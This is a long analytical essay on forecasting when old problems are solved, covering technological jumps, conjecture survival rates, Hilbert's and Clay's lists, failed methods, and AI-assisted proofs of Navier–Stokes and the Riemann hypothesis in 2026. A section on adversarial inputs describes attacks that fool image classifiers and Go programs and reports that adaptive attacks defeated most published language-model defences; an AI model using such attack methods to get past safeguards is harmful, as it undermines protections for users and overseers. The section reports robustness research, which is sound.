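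The sensitivity conjecture, from computer science, concerns functions that take a string of n bits and return a single bit. A function's sensitivity is the largest number of bits, in any one input, that would each change the output if flipped alone. Researchers had several other measures of how complicated such a function is, and knew that none could be vastly larger than another. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy asked whether the same was true of sensitivity. In 1992 Craig Gotsman and Nati Linial showed that the answer depended on a question about an n-dimensional cube. If you choose more than half of its corners, must one of them be joined by edges to many other chosen corners?

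In 2019 Hao Huang proved that if you choose more than half of the corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one of them must have at least √n chosen neighbours. He put a plus or minus sign on each edge of the cube and recorded the signs in a matrix with a row and a column for each corner. With the right choice of signs, the square of this matrix is n times the identity matrix, so half of its eigenvalues are √n and half are −√n. A nineteenth-century theorem then implies that if you keep only the rows and columns for the chosen corners, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is still at least √n. That is possible only if one of the chosen corners has at least √n chosen neighbours.

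The main argument takes up about two pages, and all the tools were available when Gotsman and Linial wrote their paper. Earlier researchers lacked the idea of using the signs in this way. No evidence available to outsiders in 2018 indicated that someone was about to find it.

Gotsman and Linial's result resembles Ribet's, because both turned an old problem into a different one. But the sensitivity conjecture was proved 27 years after Gotsman and Linial's result, while Fermat's Last Theorem was proved eight years after Ribet's. Such a reduction is public and exact, but it justifies a higher forecast only to the extent that the new problem is likely to be solved. A partly successful programme or a calculation of roughly known size is a better sign, since people can see what remains to be done. When only an idea is missing, there may be no sign at all, and the number of years the problem has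 been open may be the best guide. Forecasting from that number gave the sensitivity conjecture a 36% chance of being proved in the decade when it was, a much better forecast than for the other three problems.

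## How typical the famous cases are: wider samples and failed methods

People remember protein structure prediction, Go and Fermat's Last Theorem partly because each ended suddenly, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often old problems end this way. This selection effect can be large. Suppose researchers solve 1,000 old problems, 100 of them suddenly and 900 gradually. If people remember nine in ten of the sudden endings and one in ten of the gradual ones, they remember 90 of each, and it seems to them that half of all old problems end suddenly when only a tenth do.

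Like any collection of solutions, this calculation leaves out the problems that are still open and the methods that people once hoped would solve them. Some wider samples exist, though each has its own flaws.

### Jumps in technological trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden progress in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators. The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it arrived compared with the previous rate of progress. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention has now taken it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years.

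The researchers counted every jump of more than ten years and judged by eye whether each was clear, meaning that the earlier trend was regular enough to make the new point a surprise.

| Size of jump | Trends with at least one | Share of the 38 trends |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 20 | 53% |
| More than 10 years, and clear | 16 | 42% |
| More than 100 years | 15 | 39% |
| More than 100 years, and clear | 12 | 32% |

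*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that produced all the clear jumps of more than a century's progress: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, a German long-range gun of 1918, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

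The shares in the table are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that people had suggested as likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts treats them as a loose upper bound. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere looked at 50 technologies chosen more or less at random and found big jumps in 8% to 24% of them, depending on how strictly one counts. Technologies that jumped at all did so at a rate of about 1% a year. Multiplying the two gives a rate of roughly 0.1% to 0.2% a year for a technology one knows nothing else about. In the AI Impacts sample, the average trend had clear jumps of over a century of progress at a rate of 0.1% a year. The two studies define a big jump differently, so the agreement may be partly luck, but both suggest that a given technology is unlikely to jump in a given decade.

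Neither of the AI trends in the sample jumped by more than ten years. They were the chess record already described and the error rate in an image recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. AlexNet is often taken as the start of the deep learning era, but it was only a few years ahead of the contest's trend. The contest had run for just two years before that, so there was little trend to compare it with. A change of method can evidently matter a great deal without producing a visible jump on the measure people were watching at the time.

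The size of a jump also depends on how one extends the old trend. The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with a linear or exponential trend in ship size, it arrived about 400 years early. But the size of British warships had been accelerating along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and compared with that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. It also failed commercially, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

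Cases like this seem to be common among the jumps. Grace separates measures of how well a product does its main job from measures of useful but secondary features, such as a ship's size. The 16 trends in product features had 4.6 jumps each on average, and the other 22 trends had 0.7. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had two jumps between them, neither as large as a century of progress at the earlier rate. The German gun of 1918 could shoot 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but its shells were small and it could barely hit a target smaller than a city. Perhaps engineers could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to. If jumps are easiest on measures that few people are trying to improve, they should be rarer on problems that a whole field is working on, though six trends are too few to be sure.

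### Steady progress that looks like a leap

In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across the Atlantic in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI Impacts charted how fast a military load could cross the ocean, and the flight was 351 years ahead of the previous trend.

Aircraft hadn't suddenly become fast, however. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. What it lacked was range. It could fly a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing takes more than 1,600 miles. Suppose that aircraft had gained 6 miles an hour of speed and 100 miles of range every year from 1903. A chart of either would be a straight line. The chart of the fastest Atlantic crossing would follow the liners for 16 years and then quadruple overnight, because sixteen years of gains in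 speed would all count on the day that range passed the threshold. (Real progress was less even, especially during the war.)

The intercontinental missile of 1957 is a purer case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on how fast it is going when the engines stop. According to Grace's rough calculation, even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, many times the speed of any aircraft of the time. The first missile able to cross the ocean was therefore certain to break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic by a huge margin. Someone who had followed rocket speeds instead of that record could have predicted both the jump and its approximate size.

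Solving a scientific problem often means crossing the same kind of threshold. A proof is either complete or not, and a program either beats the world champion or doesn't. AlphaGo's victory looked less abrupt to people who had followed the ratings of Go programs. Thresholds don't explain every sudden advance, since the accuracy of protein predictions leapt in 2020 even on a fine-grained scale. But when a problem is suddenly solved on a yes-or-no measure, it is worth asking whether some underlying quantity had been improving steadily, and whether anyone could have measured it.

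### Jumps and changes of pace

Grace counted 15 of the 38 trends as having sped up or slowed down sharply at least once. In 14 of them, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She infers that anyone who sees a jump should expect further fast progress, but she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when very cold, show the pattern well. For most of the twentieth century, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by about 0.4 degrees a year, and physicists understood the leading theory to rule out anything above roughly 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 two researchers tried ceramics containing copper and oxygen, rather than metal alloys, and reached about 30 kelvin. The following year a related material passed 90 kelvin, a gain equal to about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and by 1988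 the record was around 125. The switch to ceramics was a full change of method because it opened a new class of materials to search. The best of these materials were not the first to be found.

Fourteen of the 20 trends with a jump had a sharp change of pace at the same time, and at most one of the 18 trends without a jump had any sharp change, so the two clearly go together. But the 20 trends contained 88 jumps, and as few as 14 of those may have marked a change of pace. Egypt's builders raised the record for the tallest structure from 13 metres to 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

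### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

For a conjecture, there is usually no trend to measure, only how long it stays unsolved. A list of solved conjectures makes that time look too short because it leaves out those still unsolved. In 2010, *New Scientist* magazine used the times taken to solve 18 problems to estimate an even chance that the P versus NP problem would be settled by 2024, but it is still open. The problem is whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can always find one quickly too.

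AI Impacts dealt with this by using a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. If 100 conjectures reach the age of 50 and mathematicians settle one of them that year, the estimated chance of surviving the year is 99%. Multiplying these chances across ages gives a survival curve. A conjecture posed in 1990 and still open in 2020 counts as a survivor for 30 years and then leaves the calculation, so nobody has to guess when it will be settled. The result is the near-exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years that the first section used.

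The estimator can't correct for which conjectures got onto the list. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make waits look too short. Very hard conjectures may also be more famous, which would make waits look too long. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

Hisano and Sornette found another reason for caution: the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, roughly in line with world population. At that rate, people pose more than seven times as many conjectures each year as they did a century earlier. A list compiled today therefore contains few conjectures old enough to have waited 200 years, whatever the true chance of waiting that long. Once Hisano and Sornette had dropped all waits of under 20 years, this growth alone could have produced almost exactly the curves they found for both solved and open conjectures. This is one reason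 they put so little trust in their rate of 1% a year. Combined with a growing number of mathematicians, that rate implied a 41% chance that P versus NP would be settled by 2024. The problem is still open, but that is very little evidence about whether 41% was reasonable.

If the curve really is close to exponential, the Lindy estimate is wrong in a predictable way. It is too optimistic about young conjectures and too pessimistic about old ones:

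| Age of the conjecture | Lindy, next 10 years | Half-life of 117 years, next 10 years | 1% a year, next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 33% | 6% | 10% |
| 100 years | 9% | 6% | 10% |
| 300 years | 3% | 6% | 10% |

Lipton and Regan (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, compare one version of the Lindy argument with a constant 1% chance of resolution each year. The Lindy forecaster is 75% confident that a conjecture will last at least another third of its present age. For a conjecture aged 87, that means 29 more years, and the constant rate gives almost the same confidence, just under 75%. Beyond that age the forecasts move steadily apart. For a conjecture aged 300, the Lindy forecaster is still 75% confident of another century, while the constant rate gives 37%. Lipton and Regan point out that one of the two must be wrong for old conjectures, and that only the constant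 rate has data behind it.

The near-constant rate in the survival curve is surprising, because conjectures surely differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them have a 2% chance of being solved each year and half have a 0.2% chance. At first the average is 1.1%. After a century most of the easier ones have been solved, and the average for those left is 0.45%. This sorting is the best reason to believe in something like the Lindy effect, and it should make the survival curve flatten with age. Perhaps the sorting did happen, but better methods raised the hard conjectures' chances enough to hide it. If so, the rate stayed nearly constant because two trends happened to cancel, and we have no reason to expect that to continue.

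### Lists that someone fixed in advance

One way to partly correct for selection bias is to take an old list of open problems and check what happened to every problem on it, because whoever wrote the list could not have chosen the problems by how they turned out.

David Hilbert published 23 problems in 1900. By December 2026 they stood as follows, with the year of the main or final result for those that mathematicians agree are settled:

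| Status | Problems |
|---|---|
| Settled (9) | 3, cutting up and reassembling solids (1900); 11, quadratic forms (1924); 17, sums of squares (1927); 7, transcendental numbers (1934); 19, smoothness of solutions in the calculus of variations (1957); 14, finite systems of functions (1958); 10, an algorithm for whole-number equations (1970); 21, differential equations with prescribed behaviour (1989); 18, filling space and packing spheres (1998) |
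| Disputed (5) | 1, the continuum hypothesis; 2, the consistency of arithmetic; 5, continuous groups; 13, seventh-degree equations; 15, foundations of Schubert's counting methods |
| Partly settled (2) | 6, axioms for physics; 8, prime numbers, including the Riemann hypothesis |
| Open (5) | 9, reciprocity laws; 12, extensions of number fields; 16, the arrangement of algebraic curves; 20, boundary value problems; 22, uniformisation |
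| Too vague to settle (2) | 4, geometries in which straight lines are shortest; 23, further development of the calculus of variations |

Leaving out the two vague problems, mathematicians have settled 9 of 21 (43%), or 14 of 21 (67%) if the disputed ones count. With a half-life of 117 years, 53% would be settled after 126 years, and at a rate of 1% a year, 72% would be. The list is therefore roughly consistent with the survival data. Mathematicians settled the problems at scattered dates, never more than two in a decade.

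Four of the nine answers were wholly or partly negative. Hilbert's tenth problem was to find an algorithm that could decide whether any given equation of a certain kind has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich settled it in 1970 by completing a proof that no such algorithm exists. A forecast of when people will settle a problem can therefore be quite different from a forecast of when they will find what they were looking for.

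Hilbert seems to have judged poorly which problems were close to being solved. In a well-known story, he told an audience around 1920 that he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that nobody in the room would live to see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental (not the root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients). The transcendence proof came about ten years later, and the Riemann hypothesis is still unproven.

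The Clay Mathematics Institute announced seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. The starting dates below are approximate, and some are debatable. The table counts a computer-checked proof as a solution, although the institute has formally recognised only the Poincaré conjecture as solved.

| Problem | Posed | Lindy estimate in 2000 for the next 26 years | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 16% | Solved (2026) |
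| Poincaré conjecture | 1904 | 21% | Solved (2003) |
| Navier–Stokes | 1934 | 28% | Solved (2026) |
| Hodge conjecture | 1950 | 34% | Open |
| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | 1954 | 36% | Open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | 1965 | 43% | Open |
| P versus NP | 1971 | 47% | Open |

The Lindy estimates add up to 2.3 expected solutions, and a rate of 1% a year gives 1.6. The actual number is 3, which is consistent with both. But the three solved problems are the three oldest, which had the lowest chances of being solved under the Lindy rule. If age made no difference, the odds of this would be 1 in 35. With only seven problems and some arguable dates, this is only weak evidence against Lindy.

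The timing is harder to explain by chance. If six open problems each have a 1% chance of being solved in a year, the chance that two or more are solved in the same year is about one in 700. Both 2026 solutions involved AI systems. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute describes mathematics as having entered a new era "so suddenly".

A list fixed in advance removes the bias toward problems with dramatic endings, but other biases remain. Hilbert and the Clay Mathematics Institute picked important problems that serious attempts had already failed to solve. Their lists, and Clay's million-dollar prizes, may also have drawn extra effort to those problems.

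### Neural networks that small changes can fool

Samples of problems still don't show how often promising new methods fail, so it helps to look at some methods that did much of what people hoped but didn't solve the problem.

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image recognition network mislabel almost any picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such pictures adversarial inputs. The most direct remedy is adversarial training, which Aleksander Mądry and colleagues put into its standard form in 2017. Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its error on each picture x. Adversarial training reduces the worst error that an attacker can cause:

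**Minimise the average, over all training pictures, of max L(x + δ)**

Here L is the network's error, δ is the attacker's change to the picture, and the maximum covers every change below a fixed size. For each picture, the program first finds the most damaging change it can, then trains the network on the changed picture. The aim was a network that would resist every small change, including those no attacker had tried yet.

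It delivered part of this. An ordinary network correctly classifies about 95% of a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, but close to 0% when an attacker can change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. Mądry's network got about 46% right under attack. By 2024, after seven years of work and a large increase in computing power, the best networks got about 74%. People get roughly 90% on such pictures.

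Many other defences lasted only until somebody attacked them properly. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by hiding the information that standard attacks use to find damaging changes. The researchers modified the attacks and broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

Superhuman Go programs turned out to have a similar weakness. In 2022 researchers trained a program solely to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of their games. It lets KataGo surround a group of stones, then surrounds the ring of KataGo's stones. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late to save the ring. Human amateurs can beat the attacking program. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without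 a computer's help. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, and other researchers tried repeated adversarial training and a different kind of network. These defences helped against the known attack, but in 2024 newly trained attackers beat all of them.

The main obstacle is that the defender has to move first. Adversarial training protects a network against the kinds of attack that the training process can find, but an attacker can look for other kinds. Ten more years of higher scores in ordinary games would not have revealed the weakness in KataGo, because ordinary opponents don't play in the way that exposes it. Defences for language models have the same problem. In 2025, researchers from several AI laboratories tested 12 published defences against attacks designed for each one, and most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

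### Fusion power

Fusion reactors are supposed to produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. The fuel has to be hot enough and dense enough, and has to hold its heat for long enough. Physicists multiply the three quantities together:

**Triple product = density × temperature × confinement time**

In 1968 Soviet physicists reported results from the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber with strong magnetic fields, that were far better than those of rival designs. The next year a British team took its own instruments to Moscow and confirmed the results. Laboratories worldwide switched to tokamaks, and over the following three decades the best triple product rose about ten-thousandfold. This rise was the kind of leading indicator a forecaster would want.

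By 1996 a Japanese tokamak had reached about half the triple product needed for the fuel to keep itself hot. The record had been doubling roughly every two years, so simple extrapolation put that goal in about 1998. In 1997 the European tokamak JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. Progress on the triple product then nearly stopped for more than twenty years.

The method hadn't reached a physical limit. Turbulence carries heat out of the fuel, and the surest way to slow the loss is to build a larger machine. The next one was ITER, a project so large that 35 countries are sharing the cost. Its members signed their agreement in 2006 and expected it to start up in 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, it will begin research in 2034 and use full fusion fuel in 2039. The trend had depended on laboratories being able to afford a bigger machine every few years,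 and nobody could have told from a chart of the triple product when that would end.

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out. It was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than its target received. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules of electricity, about a hundred times what the fusion released. A power station also needs walls that can survive years of neutron bombardment, and a supply of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. A reactor with 1,000 megawatts of fusion power would burn about 55 kilograms of tritium a year, roughly twice the world's civilian stock, so it would have to make its own, which no reactor has yet done on a useful scale.

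### Alzheimer's disease

The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain plaques of a protein fragment called amyloid. In the early 1990s, geneticists found that certain mutations in the gene for amyloid's parent protein cause the disease in middle age, and many researchers concluded that amyloid starts the damage. This suggested that clearing the amyloid would stop the disease.

In 1999 a vaccine that made the immune system attack amyloid cleared plaques from the brains of mice. The trial in people ended early, in 2002, after about 6% of vaccinated patients developed brain inflammation. Some vaccinated patients later died with severe dementia even though autopsies found hardly any plaque in their brains. Companies turned to antibodies, proteins that attach to amyloid and help the body remove it, but the large trials failed for more than a decade.

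The antibody lecanemab finally had some effect. In a trial with 1,795 people in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, it removed most of the amyloid that brain scans could detect. After 18 months, patients on the drug had worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 points for those on a placebo. Doctors disagree about whether a patient would notice this 27% difference. About one in eight patients on the drug had swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms. American regulators gave lecanemab full approval in 2023 and approved a similar drug, donanemab, in 2024, though neither stops the disease.

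The method therefore worked as designed without solving the problem. Amyloid begins to build up as much as 20 years before symptoms, and by the time they appear, a second protein, tau, has formed tangles inside nerve cells. These tangles match memory loss more closely than amyloid plaques do. Amyloid may start a process that then continues without it, in which case treatment has to begin much earlier. To test this, companies started trials around 2020 in people with plaques but no symptoms. Alternatively, amyloid may be only one of several causes. In either case, a forecaster tracking amyloid removal would have seen rapid success on a measure that turned out to be only loosely connected to patients' decline.

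### Why nobody knows how often new methods succeed

These cases show that a method can be sound, attract large amounts of money and improve quickly on a reasonable measure without solving the problem. They can't show how often that happens, because they were chosen as selectively as the famous successes. Measuring the rate would require a list of promising methods, with each one added when it first appeared, and nobody has kept one. The conjecture lists count problems, and the AI Impacts study counts trends.

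A list of methods that includes the failures would be hard to compile now. Historians tend to name and date a method after it has worked, and methods that led nowhere leave few records. Some failures are also temporary. Tokamaks may yet produce electricity, and a survey in 1993 would have classed neural networks for Go, which later succeeded, as a disappointment.

Drug development comes closest to having a proper record, since companies have to register most trials before they know the results. Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues counted 244 compounds that companies tested against Alzheimer's disease between 2002 and 2012, of which regulators approved one. But this is a count of compounds, and dozens of them were attempts to make the same few ideas work. If amyloid was the wrong target for patients who already had symptoms, a large share of the 243 failures came from a single mistake. A forecaster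 who gives a new method a 30% chance of suiting an old problem, as in the earlier example, has no table of past success rates that would provide a better estimate.

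## AI proofs of 2025 and 2026: one new method applied to many old problems

In 2025 and 2026, researchers gave large language models thousands of open mathematics problems. For several batches, we know roughly how many problems the models tried and how many they solved, which is the nearest thing we have to a record of a new method's failures as well as its successes. If AI was a shared method change, one that raises the hazard rate of many problems at once, then unrelated problems of all ages should have been solved at well above the usual rate.

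### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

The first problems to be solved were minor ones posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left thousands of questions of widely varying difficulty. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts how the site became an informal test for language models. In December 2025 two friends in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, started giving batches of the problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning they seemed to have solved one, but Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. On 4 January 2026 they got a solution to Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

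The unit distance conjecture, disproved in May, was much more important. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians generally believed the limit he proposed. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof's correctness in a companion paper, which also contained a simpler version of the proof written by humans.

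In August OpenAI announced ten more results, and results on the best-known problems followed that autumn. The table shows each problem's chance of being solved in 2026 under Laplace's rule. Some starting dates are approximate.

| Announced in 2026 | Problem | Posed | Laplace's rule for 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | 1.2% | False |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes | 1934 | 1.1% | Smooth flows can break down |
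| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture | 1991 | 2.8% | True |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 0.6% | True |
| 2 December | Invariant subspace problem | 1930s | 1.1% | No |

The local smoothing conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models found the proof on 18 October and had a computer-checked version in Lean the next day. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only the year before.

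The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable Hilbert space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself, as a rotation in ordinary space does with its axis. An Anthropic model built an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a 2026 post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that the paper presenting the operator is five pages long.

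### Navier–Stokes: an AI proof alongside a human programme

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

**∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0**

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. The term (u·∇)u describes how the flow carries its own velocity along, which can concentrate motion into ever smaller regions, while ν∇²u smooths the motion out. The prize problem is to determine whether this smoothing always prevents a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth from breaking down in a finite time. An example of a breakdown would solve the problem even if a smooth outside force helped to cause it.

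Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a promising way to construct a breakdown. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains their strategy, which is roughly as follows.

1. Start with a smooth flow and add a small, localised ripple on a much finer scale.
2. The larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple has almost no effect on the larger flow.
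3. Once the ripple is strong enough to dominate, it plays the part of the larger flow, and a still finer ripple grows on top of it.

If each stage takes half as long as the last, infinitely many stages fit into a finite time, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to 2. (These timings are only an illustration.)

Earlier constructions of this kind needed an outside force that wasn't smooth. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used a good deal of AI input to find constructions with a smooth force for several fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They had planned to spend longer rewriting the arguments, but published in early September 2026 because of what Tao calls external events. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own solution for Navier–Stokes.

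Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI had written out its results fully in Lean. However, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. The computer has therefore confirmed the theorem but not the written argument. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, a breakdown with no outside force.

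Specialists had some warning. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) called an AI-generated solution an "increasingly realistic scenario". Alpöge writes, after the fact, that an earlier OpenAI result on the Ehrhart conjecture had convinced him that Navier–Stokes would be solved. The human programme was also an early sign, much as Hamilton's was for the Poincaré conjecture, and AI does not account for the whole rise in the hazard rate.

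### The Riemann hypothesis: an attempt that failed in August

The Riemann hypothesis is about the function

**ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …**

The sum is finite only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, every s for which ζ(s) = 0, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the usual formula for estimating their number is off by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x never grows much faster than √x, which is a million when x is a trillion. A zero with a real part of 0.6 would eventually allow errors of around x^0.6, which is 16 million for the same x.

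In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude, its language model, to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but improved a related result about the primes. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Three months later Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it, along with a generalisation to a wider family of functions.

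*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis (2026)* maps the argument, which has four main steps:

1. **Add up the primes.** Take a weighted sum over the primes and their powers up to x, and subtract its expected size. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would make the remainder swing up and down, in swings that grow faster than √x.
2. **Put a ceiling on the remainder.** Alpöge and Claude prove that a certain positive combination of such remainders stays below roughly √x. The ceiling holds for every x between some number Y and Y^(3/2), and one can find such stretches however far out one looks.
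3. **Rule out zeros on one side.** These stretches are long enough that a zero to the right of 1/2 would push the remainder through the ceiling somewhere. So there are no such zeros.
4. **Use symmetry.** Zeros come in pairs, placed like mirror images on either side of 1/2. With none on the right, there are none on the left.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the second step. Alpöge says it descends from an argument by Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, a simpler setting in which polynomials largely take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses repeated roots. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if every solution to some equation is a root of that polynomial ten times over, the equation has at most 100 solutions. Detecting a repeated root requires differentiation, and nobody knew how to differentiate whole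 numbers in a useful sense.

Alpöge and Claude instead used theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The modular forms in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem are the simplest functions of this type. Each lift is equivalent to one more repetition. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or a million lifts when X is a trillion.

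The first entry in Alpöge's timeline is dated 6 October, so the work took about six weeks. It was closer to collaboration than to automation. Alpöge had found a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting in the real problem. By his account, Claude then "far outpaced" him, and parts of the argument are outside his expertise.

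Few forecasters expected this. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. That was still well above the historical rate of 1% a year for each problem, which would give about a 5% chance that any of the five open problems would be solved in a full year.

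### What a Lean check establishes

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional paper. Kevin Buzzard, who had checked the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, had explained a week earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that judging such a release requires establishing four things.

- **The statement in Lean has to be the right one.** Buzzard gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any purported proof.
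- **The code has to compile.** This can be hard for sheer size. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines for Fermat, and Anthropic had to lend him access to a larger one.
- **The code has to prove that statement** and not a subtly different one. A program called a comparator tests this by matching the theorem against a trusted copy.
- **The proof must not exploit a bug in Lean.** Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through, so people also run the proof through checkers that others have written independently.

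The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's code passed on all four counts within a day. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two of the checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) separately confirmed that the argument depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions.

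On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a rival proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and that another mathematician had been reading for months. Within about eight hours, Vakil added that readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

A successful check guarantees that a theorem is true but doesn't explain why. Alpöge had also generated a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he thought too unreadable to publish. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked that day's three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them, and put this one last.

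The gap has begun to close. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein is writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, but its 265-page draft still assumes thirteen statements without proof. In early December there was no complete account that a mathematician could read from beginning to end. The five-page paper on invariant subspaces suggests that AI proofs don't have to be this long, and some of the length may remain because people have had little time to shorten it.

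Understanding affects what people can do with a result. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knew of no direct practical implications of the hundreds of results OpenAI published in October, and that their eventual value would depend on someone, human or AI, understanding and applying the ideas.

### How many problems the models failed to solve

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes them as organised into 372 groups of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reported a solution or substantial progress on about 9%, but not on the rest. If those problems had the 117-year half-life found for conjectures on Wikipedia, about 24 of them (0.6%) would be solved in a year.

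Dividing 9% by 0.6% gives a fifteenfold rise in the hazard rate, but the two figures measure different things, partly because the 372 results behind the 9% include partial progress. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 234, or 6% of those tried. In another 27%, the model had settled only special cases. When the paper was written, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, equal to 4% of the problems tried. Buzzard later found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. OpenAI withdrew three papers that had a sign error, none of which had been checked in Lean.

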